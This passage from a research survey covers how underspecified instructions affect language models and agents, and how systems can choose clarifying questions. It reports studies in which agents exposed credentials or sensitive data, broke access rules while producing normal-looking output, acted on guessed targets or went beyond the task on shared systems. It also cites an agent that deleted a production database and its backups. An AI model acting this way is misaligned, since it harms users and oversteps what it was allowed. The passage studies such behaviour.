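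That stability suggests that adding a requirement now interferes less with the others than it did in 2024. The comparison is loose, though, because Xu and colleagues kept only tasks in which a strong model had met every requirement at least once in eight attempts. This removed impossible combinations, whereas some requirements in the older study conflicted. Models also kept following early requirements as a conversation grew from four to ten turns, at least in the part of the benchmark that tests format rules.

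Letting Qwen3.5-27B reason before it answered raised its share of perfect responses on the format rules from 22.3% to 37.6%. Reasoning also made responses longer. For the two Qwen models tested this way, they grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

### What is worth stating

Many developers keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, in their software projects. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that these files did not generally help agents complete more tasks, and that they increased costs by over 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions in the files, but the project overviews that model providers recommend didn't help. Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for practices that differ from the norm. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python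 projects, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 10 points. Instructions about house style may still be useful, since code can pass its tests and still break a team's conventions.

Accurate detail in a prompt can even make a model's output worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which models consistently did better after the researchers made the prompt less precise. In some of them, a stated limit on the input had led the model to try an optimized algorithm, which it got wrong. Without the limit, it wrote a simpler program that worked for any input. The researchers chose these problems because the models' results improved, so they show how extra detail can cause errors but not how often it does.

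Agents in *AM-Bench*, however, rarely kept to restrictions that the user had not stated. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to specify, before handing over a task, which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. For example, permission to read a report should be separate from permission to open the records behind it. Users should then say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. Huang and colleagues base this advice on their results but have not tested whether following it helps.

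## What happens to results as detail is removed

Advice about what to put in an instruction depends on which omissions harm results most. Several research groups have tested this by keeping a task and its scoring fixed and changing only the instruction.

### Short and long descriptions of the same program

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, did this for 284 programming problems with a method they call PartialOrderEval. The problems ask for 164 short Python functions and 120 scientific programs in C++. Half of the C++ problems require OpenMP, a system for running parts of a program in parallel on several processor cores. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a detailed description of a correct solution, and a smaller model condensed that description into summaries of between 10 and 200 words. The barest instruction contained only the function's name, its inputs and any code it had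 to import.

The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from 2024, solved.

| Description | Python | Parallel C++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Full | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| The original benchmark's own description | 0.87 | 0.67 |

On the Python problems, success reached 0.80 at 50 words and 0.86 at 100, then changed little. On the parallel programs, success rose another 17 points beyond 200 words. C++ problems without parallelism fell in between, with 0.90 at 150 words and 0.98 with the full description. These results are direct evidence that harder tasks need longer instructions, at least for a given model.

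However, many of the extra words explain how to do the task rather than what the user wants. One 25-word summary describes how to divide the input into chunks, sum each chunk and then correct the partial sums, but the original description of the same problem already states the goal and gives an example. The parallel problems also started from a higher score than the Python ones, probably because a function name such as "prefixSum" identifies a standard operation. So the model could often identify what to compute but needed help computing it in parallel. Conditional task complexity counts both kinds of information, because both lengthen the program that reaches a given score, but only information about what the user wants reduces latitude.

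Part of the gap in results between 200 words and the full text also comes from how Zi and colleagues prepared the full descriptions. They wanted these to work, so they edited or regenerated any that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could not reliably use, including 19 of the 60 for parallel programs.

The exact word counts won't carry over to current models. The eight models tested, from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, are small or dated, and even among them the larger ones needed less detail. Given a random 80% of the paragraphs in the full description, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 77% of the parallel problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 43%. On the Python problems, their scores were much closer, at 75% and 59%.

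That experiment also shows that length is a crude measure of detail. On the Python problems, the 14B model did better with a 50-word summary (0.80) than with four fifths of the full text (0.75). A good summary keeps the details that matter most, while deleting paragraphs at random sometimes removes one the rest of the text depends on.

To find out which details matter, Zi and colleagues had a language model label the contents of every summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, however short they were. Longer ones more often described the inputs and outputs, how to handle unusual cases, and the steps of the solution. These details may explain the longer summaries' higher scores, but the researchers did not remove each kind separately to check.

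The value of detail probably also depends on how many answers the user would accept. Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, compared vague and detailed versions of 30 reasoning tasks. Detail raised accuracy by 47 points on mathematical problems but by only two on decision-making scenarios. This is weak evidence, because there were only six tasks of each kind, all written by GPT-4. But the difference is plausible, because removing a condition from a mathematical problem can change its answer or leave it without a definite one, while a question about what someone should do can have several good answers however detailed it is.

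### Two agents, one specification

Some choices that don't matter to the user start to matter when several agents share the work. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this on 51 tasks that each ask for a class, a group of functions that work on the same stored data. In one condition, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's code, and a script joined the halves. The table shows the average percentage of tests the classes passed.

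| Documentation of the functions | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with worked examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Full, without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Simplified | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8 | 24.6 |

Suppose the class stores job advertisements. It can keep them in a list or in a dictionary, which looks items up by a key, and either would suit the user. A single agent can pick one and use it throughout. But if one of two agents writes functions that add to a list and the other writes functions that search a dictionary, the combined code will fail even if each half is sensible.

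Even strong shared habits don't keep two agents consistent when an instruction leaves many choices open. If each agent independently picks the more popular of two options 95% of the time, they agree on any one choice 90.5% of the time, but on all of ten choices only 37% of the time. Leaving these choices open can therefore be harmless with one agent but harmful with two, so the specification has to settle questions that the user has no opinion about.

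The experiment exaggerates the problem, because Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. The two agents also couldn't see the code that sets up the shared data, while the single agent could. In a further experiment, coordination accounted for 16 points of the gap and this hidden code for 11. Both conditions lost about 33 points between the top and bottom rows, so the results don't show that a pair of agents loses more points than a single agent when documentation is missing. But the pair started from a lower score, and kept only 42% of it, compared with 63% for the single agent.

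Chacón Sartori then gave the two incompatible halves to a third agent to merge. When the agent had the full documentation, its merged class passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as a single agent working from the start. Giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves instead of the documentation did not help. The third agent may have rewritten the class from the documentation, in which case the 88.9% would just repeat the single-agent result.

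### Goals, context and restrictions

*AM-Bench* removes each kind of detail separately, whereas the experiments so far removed several together. Huang and colleagues wrote a complete version of each of the 48 tasks and six others that each make one kind of information ambiguous or leave it out. The *goal* is the result the user wants, the *context* is what the agent needs to know to produce it, such as which data source to trust, and the *constraints* are restrictions on what the agent may do. Every pairing of model and harness attempted each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

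The researchers counted a run as completed if it produced the required output and took the required steps, and as compliant if the log showed no forbidden action. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each criterion and the average number of tokens per run.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Both | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 127,000 |
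| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138,000 |

In 80% of runs with a missing goal, the agent broke no rule and did not finish the work. This wastes the user's time, but the user can see that something went wrong.

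Unclear context can also add unnecessary work. In one task, the agent must produce a sales report. The complete version tells it to use only the authoritative data source, while the ambiguous version tells it to determine the appropriate context from the available sources. GLM-5.3, running in the Codex harness, consulted irrelevant sources in 75% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1% of runs with complete instructions.

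The completion figures partly reflect strict scoring. When context is removed from the sales task, the request no longer names the tool for submitting the report or the expected output files, but the evaluator still requires both. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the content checks and might have satisfied a user who only wanted the report, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a required step and opened a preview dashboard.

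Results on complete instructions were a poor guide to results on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna met both criteria most often with all the information, but came fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the other six versions. A benchmark of carefully written tasks may therefore favour a different model from the one that handles hurried requests best.

### Rules the agents never saw

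Compliance fell furthest when constraints were missing. Some decline was inevitable because the scoring included rules the agents had not seen. One of the researchers' cases suggests that the study's design also pushed agents towards violations.

In this case, the agent must find three possible times for a meeting with a customer and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids tools that expose credentials, protected profiles or validation packets. The validation-packet tool's description repeats the warning and adds that the packet contains protected credentials and "is not needed". The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition, changes the tool's description to offer "the complete validation packet for this task", and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

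An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but the evaluator records a violation. A careful human assistant would probably open it too. This version removes both the user's rule and the warning on the tool, and it invites the agent to do what the rule forbade. Only the missing rule is something a user would ordinarily leave out. The researchers' guide for writing these versions allowed such invitations but didn't require them, so other tasks may not contain one. It did call for less detailed descriptions of the restricted tools throughout.

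A cleaner test would remove the user's rule but leave the tools' warnings in place. Compliance would probably be higher than 4.7%, but the published results aren't enough to estimate by how much.

Still, the agents' behaviour changed along with the fairness of the scoring. Huang and colleagues examined 33 tasks in which GLM-5.3, running in Codex, had access to both kinds of restricted tool in every version. The model exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with complete instructions, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing constraints. A user who had the rule in mind would have suffered the exposure whoever was to blame. The 4.7% is therefore some evidence about the risk to such a user when tools carry uninformative labels, but very little evidence about the agents' judgement.

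The version with ambiguous constraints tests judgement more fairly, because it keeps part of the rule. In the meeting task, the agent must not retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" and has to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. The tools' descriptions are still misleading, because they present both the profile and the packet as part of the final submission.

Even a reader who checked the output closely would sometimes have missed the violations. DeepSeek-v4-Pro ran a task about website access logs 12 times, six with complete instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent had broken an access rule in five of the runs.

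Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped. No agent received a reply in the experiment. Instead, the researchers took each run in which the agent had asked for information and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. For a single run, the estimate is

(1 − C) × J + C × F,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run was both completed and compliant, and F is the average of J over the three matching runs with complete instructions.

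When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, which raised the estimated share of successful runs from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, because a missing constraint is less obvious than a missing goal and gives them no reason to ask. The matching complete runs succeeded 64.8% of the time, so the estimated gain from asking was 3.2 percentage points (0.049 × 0.648). With ambiguous constraints, the gain was 3.1 points.

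These estimates are generous. They are calculated as if the user answered any question by supplying everything that was missing, and they ignore violations that came before the question. On the other hand, they cover only the questions these systems happened to ask. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, and agents in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often agents ask.

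### Acting on the wrong thing

The objection about hidden rules is weaker when an agent can see that an instruction is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* presents UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine tasks involved in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the purpose, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and can't be undone.

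The agents ran commands without asking for approval. A program then compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and one run can count in both of the last two columns.

| Version of the instruction | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Too broad |
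|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Purpose clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Purpose vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Each row averages over the other two differences, so the first row includes instructions with a vague purpose. That may be one reason nearly a third of actions were too broad even when the target was named exactly.

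The vaguest instructions refer to the target with a phrase like "the old one", which matches several objects. The agent can list them and see that it doesn't know which one the user means. Agents still acted in 59.5% of these runs, compared with 70.9% when the instruction named the target. They usually picked a plausible object from what they found.

Agents acted almost as often when they could do more damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones. An agent that weighed the consequences would need to be surer of the user's meaning before changing a shared production system. The researchers cite a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups.

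The type of system mattered more than the warning in the instruction. Agents went too far in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing issues and project boards, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. A misreading in the first kind of task usually affects one item, but in the other two the agent often acts through settings that many services share, so even a command aimed at the right service can affect others.

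The abstract's figure of 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossing at least one boundary counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the figure was between 27.0% and 46.3%, depending on the model and harness. The experiment covered only three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. DeepSeek-v4 acted most often, in 83% of runs, so it has more weight in the table's averages than the other two.

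### Well-sourced answers to a different question

Underspecification is harder to see when the product is a written report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They first collected the questions that three junior researchers asked such an agent over two weeks. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researchers reworded the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information concerned scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%, and some questions lacked more than one of these.

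Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the answers against what the complete question had asked for. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, the agent DR Tulu averaged 0.79 with complete questions. Its average fell to 0.69 without preferences, though this drop was not statistically significant, to 0.62 without scope, and to 0.57 with vague words in place of technical terms. With all three changes, it averaged 0.29. Across three agents and three benchmarks, making all three changes lowered scores by 26% to 65%.

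Removing detail affected the citations much less. DR Tulu's cited sources supported its claims about half the time, and GPT-5.4's about 70% of the time, whether or not the question was complete. Checking the references would therefore not show a reader that the answer had drifted from the intended question. Even with the least detailed questions, 48% to 93% of responses, depending on the agent and benchmark, did not mention that anything was missing.

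One question is about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its answer was reasonable for the shortened question. As in *AM-Bench*, the lower score measures the loss to a user who wanted something more specific and isn't evidence of poor research.

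Removing other details did not lower the score. DR Tulu's answer to a question about how the drug methotrexate works against "moderate-to-severe" eczema scored a perfect 1.0 with or without those words, because the evidence it discussed concerned moderate and severe cases. When a question about treating the mineral zeolite with sodium hydroxide mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still discussed both substances and scored higher than before. In both cases the agent's prior, or the literature it found, supplied the missing detail.

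When questions were incomplete, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question. In most comparisons, more of the terms were absent from the question, the earlier searches and the documents found so far. The agents probably filled the gaps with these terms from the models' training. They also moved between topics more often and found more new documents, but did not make more use of those findings in later searches.

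### Disagreement as a measure

All these experiments compare the result with a complete instruction or a correct solution, but someone who has written only a short instruction has neither. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that doesn't require a correct solution. They have a model write several programs from the same instruction, then run the programs on many inputs. The *incoherence* I is the probability that two of the programs, chosen at random, give different outputs on a random input.

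Let E be the probability that a random program gives the wrong output on a random input. If two programs are both right, they agree, so every disagreement involves at least one wrong output. The chance that the first is wrong is E, and so is the chance that the second is wrong, which means that the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed 2E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E.

If the programs disagree 30% of the time, we can tell that their average error rate is at least 15% without knowing which outputs are wrong.

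Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the problem sets MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs for each problem and 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP problems on which a model made errors, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. When the programs agreed, the average error rate on MBPP was still 19%, compared with 30% across all problems. Comparing more programs helped, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs revealed 40% of the problems with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

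Disagreement between sampled programs can also be used to estimate latitude in bits. If s is the probability that two sampled programs behave identically on every input, the estimate is −log₂ s. When the model's programs show N different behaviours equally often, s is 1/N and the estimate equals log₂ N, the latitude as defined earlier. If the four readings of "remove duplicates" were equally common, s would be 1/4 and the estimate would be two bits.

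But a model doesn't write all the permitted behaviours equally often. If it keeps the first copy of each number in 97% of its programs and drops all repeated numbers in the other 3%, s is about 0.94 and the estimate is 0.09 bits. The instruction still permits as many behaviours as before, but the estimate is lower because it measures the spread of the model's answers, which depends on the model's prior and settings. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of faulty MBPP problems that disagreement revealed rose from 54% to 81%. Disagreement is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an instruction, with the same model and settings, than for measuring the latitude of one.

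Valentin and colleagues also assume that each problem has exactly one correct behaviour, which lets them guarantee that disagreement never raises a false alarm. The guarantee fails when the user has left a choice open on purpose, as with the function that may return any position where a value occurs. Disagreement then reflects intended latitude rather than underspecification, and only the user can tell which it is.

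The opposite failure is more serious. If every sample makes the same wrong assumption, incoherence is zero even though the error may be 100%. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that this happens often with incomplete instructions. One possible remedy is to deliberately give the agents different habits, as Chacón Sartori did with lists and dictionaries. A program that compared the two halves of each class found an average of 1.0 conflicts with full documentation and 1.6 with names and inputs only. With names and inputs only, 97% of the tasks it flagged later failed. But this method finds only the kinds of open choices that someone thought to test.

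Missing restrictions are especially easy to overlook when users compare runs. GLM-5.3 exposed sensitive data in 98 of 99 runs, so a user who compared them would have found almost no inconsistency to question.

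## How to choose clarifying questions

Comparing several programs written from the same instruction can reveal a choice that the instruction left open, but only the user can make that choice. A system can compare the programs itself and ask the user about inputs on which they differ. Users have limited patience and sometimes answer wrongly, so a good question is easy to answer and rules out many of the remaining possible behaviours.

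### Ask, discard, repeat

The basic procedure comes from program synthesis. The system finds an input on which two programs consistent with the user's specification so far give different outputs. It asks the user what the output should be, discards every program that gives a different one, and repeats. It stops when no such input is left, because all the remaining programs then behave identically.

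*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) combines this kind of questioning with a constraint solver, a tool that searches for values that make a logical formula true and can therefore find distinguishing inputs. In lecture slides on this work, Seshia gives the task of turning off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number, so that 11010 becomes 11000. A program that turns off only the rightmost 1 also fits that example. The input 10110 distinguishes the two programs, because the intended one returns 10000 and the other returns 10100.

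Researchers call whatever answers the questions an *oracle*. When the questions are about what a person wants, the oracle has to be that person. Jha and colleagues also used their method to make sense of deliberately obscured malware, where the obscured program can serve as the oracle because running it on any input gives the right answer.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, later developed a general theory of such methods and related their speed to the teaching dimension when the set of candidates is finite. Some of the questions they cover are hard for people to answer. One widely used variant shows the oracle a whole program and asks for an input on which the program fails. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, point out that a person can't easily judge whether a whole program is correct,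 so they ask only for the output on one input at a time.

### The fewest questions that can work

Suppose N behaviours remain and every question has a yes-or-no answer. Each question splits the remaining behaviours into two groups, and in the worst case the intended one is in the larger group, which contains at least half of them. After k questions, at least N/2ᵏ behaviours can remain, so in the worst case the system needs at least log₂ N questions to identify the intended behaviour. If each question has up to m possible answers, it needs at least log N / log m.

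The average can be lower when some behaviours are more likely than others. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use a formula that shows by how much. If B is the intended behaviour and A is the answer to a question, then

H(B|A) = H(B) − H(A).

Asking a question reduces uncertainty about the intended behaviour, on average, by the entropy of the answer, because the behaviour fully determines the answer. A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so identifying the behaviour takes at least H(B) yes-or-no questions on average, where H(B) is the entropy of the prior in bits. If the system is already 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, asking for it removes only 0.47 bits on average.

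Yingfei Xiong, one of Ji's co-authors, illustrates this in the slides *交互式程序综合中的问题选择* ("Question Selection in Interactive Program Synthesis"). There are 1,000 candidate programs, from "x > 0" to "x > 999", and the system can ask whether the program should answer yes for a given x. Asking about 1, 2, 3 and so on in order takes between one and 999 questions. If all the programs are equally likely, halving the range each time takes nine or ten, as with the 1,000 cut-offs discussed earlier. The lower bound is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97.

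Now suppose "x > 0" has a probability of 0.5005 and each of the others has 0.0005. The best first question is whether the program should answer yes for 1. About half the time the answer is yes, which leaves only "x > 0". Otherwise 999 equally likely programs remain, and halving takes another 9.97 questions on average. The overall average is

1 + 0.4995 × 9.97 ≈ 5.98,

which is almost exactly the entropy of this prior.

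Users who want the common program now answer one question instead of ten, while everyone else answers one more than before. A mistaken prior therefore does fairly little harm here. If nobody wanted "x > 0", the system would ask each user one unnecessary question, whereas a ranking function with the same prior would give every user the wrong program.

### Choosing the next question

A badly chosen sequence of questions may never identify what the user wants. Ji and colleagues describe a small language whose programs take two numbers, x and y. A program can return 0, x or y. It can also compare two of these three values and return x if the first is no larger than the second, or y otherwise. These programs have nine distinct behaviours. If the user wants the smaller of x and y, asking for the correct outputs for (1, 2) and (2, 1) is enough to identify that behaviour. But a system that only asks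 about inputs where x is 0 and y is not negative will never distinguish a user who wants the smaller number from one who always wants 0.

Ji and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the fewest questions on average is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. They therefore use a strategy called *minimax branch*, which looks only one question ahead. Let w(q, a) be the total probability of the programs that give answer a to question q. The strategy picks the q for which

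max w(q, a), taken over all answers a,

is smallest. In other words, it picks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the least probability. Tiwari and colleagues, who worked on the same problem independently, instead pick the question whose answer has the highest entropy. The table applies both criteria to the nine programs, treating them as equally likely.

| Input (x, y) | How the nine programs split | Most programs that can remain | Entropy of the answer |
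|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 4, 4 and 1 | 4 | 1.39 bits |
| (0, 1) | 6 and 3 | 6 | 0.92 bits |
| (0, 0) | All 9 agree | 9 | 0 bits |

The two criteria always agree on yes-or-no questions, because both select the most even split. They can disagree when there are more answers. Suppose 100 equally likely programs remain. One question splits them into two groups of 50, and another splits them into a group of 52 and four groups of 12. Minimax branch selects the first because it leaves 50 programs in the worst case, rather than 52. The entropy criterion selects the second because its 48% chance of leaving only 12 programs raises the average information gained to 1.96 bits, compared with one bit for the first.

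### Working from a sample

Both criteria depend on the outputs of all the remaining programs, which are impossible to compute when there are too many programs to list. *SampleSy*, the first of two algorithms by Ji and colleagues, instead draws a random sample of these programs and uses a constraint solver to find the input that best splits the sample. It draws new samples while the user is thinking, so the next question appears within two seconds.

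A small sample of programs is usually enough, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can be accurate. With at most 20 programs, SampleSy asked only 3.6% more questions on program-repair tasks than with up to 5,000, and 0.5% more on text-editing tasks. With only two programs, it did clearly worse.

The second algorithm, *EpsSy*, accepts a small risk of error to ask fewer questions. Xiong gives the example of one program with a probability of 0.997 and three others with 0.001 each. SampleSy would keep asking until it had ruled out all but one, but returning the first program immediately would be wrong only 0.3% of the time. EpsSy stops when nearly all the sampled programs behave alike. It can also take a guess from an ordinary synthesizer and test it with questions on which at least half of the sampled programs disagree with it. A wrong guess has roughly an even chance of passing each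 test, and so about a 3% chance of passing the five that EpsSy normally requires.

Ji and colleagues tested the algorithms on 166 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly, and compared them with a system that picks distinguishing inputs at random, which was the usual practice at the time.

| Method | Average questions, program repair | Average questions, text editing |
|---|---|---|
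| Random distinguishing inputs | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The text-editing tasks typically had about 4 × 10²⁵ candidate programs. If all of them behaved differently, identifying one would take at least 86 yes-or-no questions. SampleSy needed only three or four questions because each user answer was a whole piece of text, which can eliminate a huge number of programs at once, and because many programs gave identical results on the available data.

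EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6% of cases. Its error guarantee, like Chan and Cotterell's, assumes that users' intentions follow the prior. In Xiong's example, stopping early gives the wrong program to every user who wanted one of the three unlikely programs.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the burden on users when a system asks too many questions or too few. They ran variants of their system on 791 text-editing tasks, again with simulated users. They counted a question as unnecessary if the system's current program already gave the right output for the row it asked about. If the system stopped asking while its program was still wrong, the user had to find a faulty row unaided.

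| How the system chose questions | Unnecessary questions | Times the user had to find an error |
|---|---|---|
| It asked none | 0 | 4,840 |
| Considered nearly every row | 5,082 | 3 |
| Considered a few rows from each group with similar inputs and outputs | 783 | 139 |
| Considered a few rows from each group with similar outputs | 276 | 193 |

When the system considered nearly every row, it caught almost all the errors but asked more than six unnecessary questions per task, because some unlikely program nearly always disagreed with the others on at least one row. Grouping the rows by the form of their outputs removed most of these questions. If a program is supposed to extract years and most of its outputs have four digits, a row where it returns something else is a good one to ask about. With this method, the system finished 690 tasks within three rounds, compared with 109 when users had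 to find every faulty row. Tiwari and colleagues consider missed errors generally worse than unnecessary questions, but warn that too many such questions can irritate users and make them distrust the system.

### Questions about a language model's programs

A constraint solver can find distinguishing inputs in a small DSL, but this is rarely practical for general Python programs. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) instead use a system called *TiCoder*, in which a language model writes both the candidate programs and the tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group (passing or failing) by the size of the larger. A 50–50 split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.11. TiCoder then shows the user the test with the highest score.

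Lahiri, one of TiCoder's developers, gives the example of a user who asks for a program to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder first asks whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. The first test could remove faulty programs but could not show whether to keep duplicates, because neither list contained any.

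Fakhoury and colleagues tried this approach with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. For each of three tasks, participants had to find the correct program among five suggestions, using a different version of the assistant each time. They were right 40% of the time without test questions and 84% of the time when the assistant first asked them to accept or reject two tests. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 40%. Participants reported less mental effort with either kind of question and took no longer overall.

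The study was small, and its design favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that each exposed one or two of the four faulty programs, so correct answers always shortened the list. In real use, a test may not expose any faulty programs. Participants could also use the tests when they checked the remaining programs, so better questions may not account for the whole improvement.

A clarifying question can also be an ordinary sentence. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies the entropy criterion to such questions. A language model proposes a set of solutions and several questions, then works out the answer each solution implies for each question. The method chooses the question that divides the solutions most evenly by answer, since this has the highest *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty.

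They first tested this on a version of Twenty Questions where the model had to guess an animal within ten questions. At each turn, the model wrote five possible questions and judged them against 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. It found the animal more reliably this way than when it asked a question directly or wrote five and picked the one it thought best. On 48 programming tasks, choosing test questions by information gain also produced more accurate code after four questions.

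Both advantages were smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models are much stronger than either, so they may gain less from an explicit calculation.

In the guessing game, the method worked worse when it weighted the animals by the model's probabilities than when it treated them as equally likely. The researchers picked the 15 secret animals arbitrarily, so there was no reason for their choices to match those probabilities. Real requests do cluster, so priors could still help in choosing questions about them.

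### Asking about general behaviour

Even a very informative input can make a poor question if it is hard for the user to answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She gives one edited photo as an example, but many programs fit it. The photo that best distinguishes these programs might show a crowd, and Alice would have to mark each face correctly.

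Their tool, *Socrates*, instead describes an imaginary photo and offers a choice of answers about who should remain visible. In the photo, Alice is blonde and smiling, X, on the far left, is smiling but not blonde, and Y is blonde but not smiling.

| Candidate program | Who remains visible | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and X |
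| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | X | None of the above |

One answer is enough to identify any of these four programs, so it carries two bits if they are equally likely.

To build such a question, Socrates first works out the conditions under which each pair of candidates must give different results. It combines conditions into a short description of an input that separates as many pairs as possible. It then groups the candidates by their results on that input, merging groups until there are at most four of similar size. For each group, it finds the shortest statement that is true only of that group's results. A language model then puts the question into English. The method resembles minimax branch, with an added penalty for complicated questions.

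Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured JSON data, image editing and image search. With a simulated user, Socrates found the intended program every time. The earlier methods, including SampleSy, failed on 14% to 37% of tasks, depending on the method and type of data.

Socrates's perfect score mostly confirms that the tool works as designed. The researchers always included the intended program among the candidates, the simulated user never made a mistake, and they prove that Socrates must succeed under those conditions. Most of the earlier methods' failures occurred because those methods stop asking questions once the remaining programs agree on a fixed collection of inputs, whereas a program counted as correct only if it matched the intended one on every possible input. Someone converting a single spreadsheet may not need a program that meets that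 standard.

The stronger evidence comes from 18 computer science students who answered both kinds of question. The table shows how often their answers were correct.

| Type of task | Multiple-choice questions | Questions asking for an output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

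Students were 38% more accurate with multiple-choice questions than when they typed their answers, and took about as long. The gain in accuracy was smallest for tables, but typing out a table took much longer than choosing an option.

### When the user answers wrongly

The methods described so far discard a program as soon as it contradicts one answer, so a single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the intended program. Suppose a user wants "x > 700" from the 1,000 threshold programs. The first question is whether the program should answer yes for 500, and the user says yes by mistake. The system now considers only "x > 0" to "x > 499". The user correctly answers no to every later question, and the system returns "x > 499". The answers are consistent with each other, so the system cannot detect the mistake.

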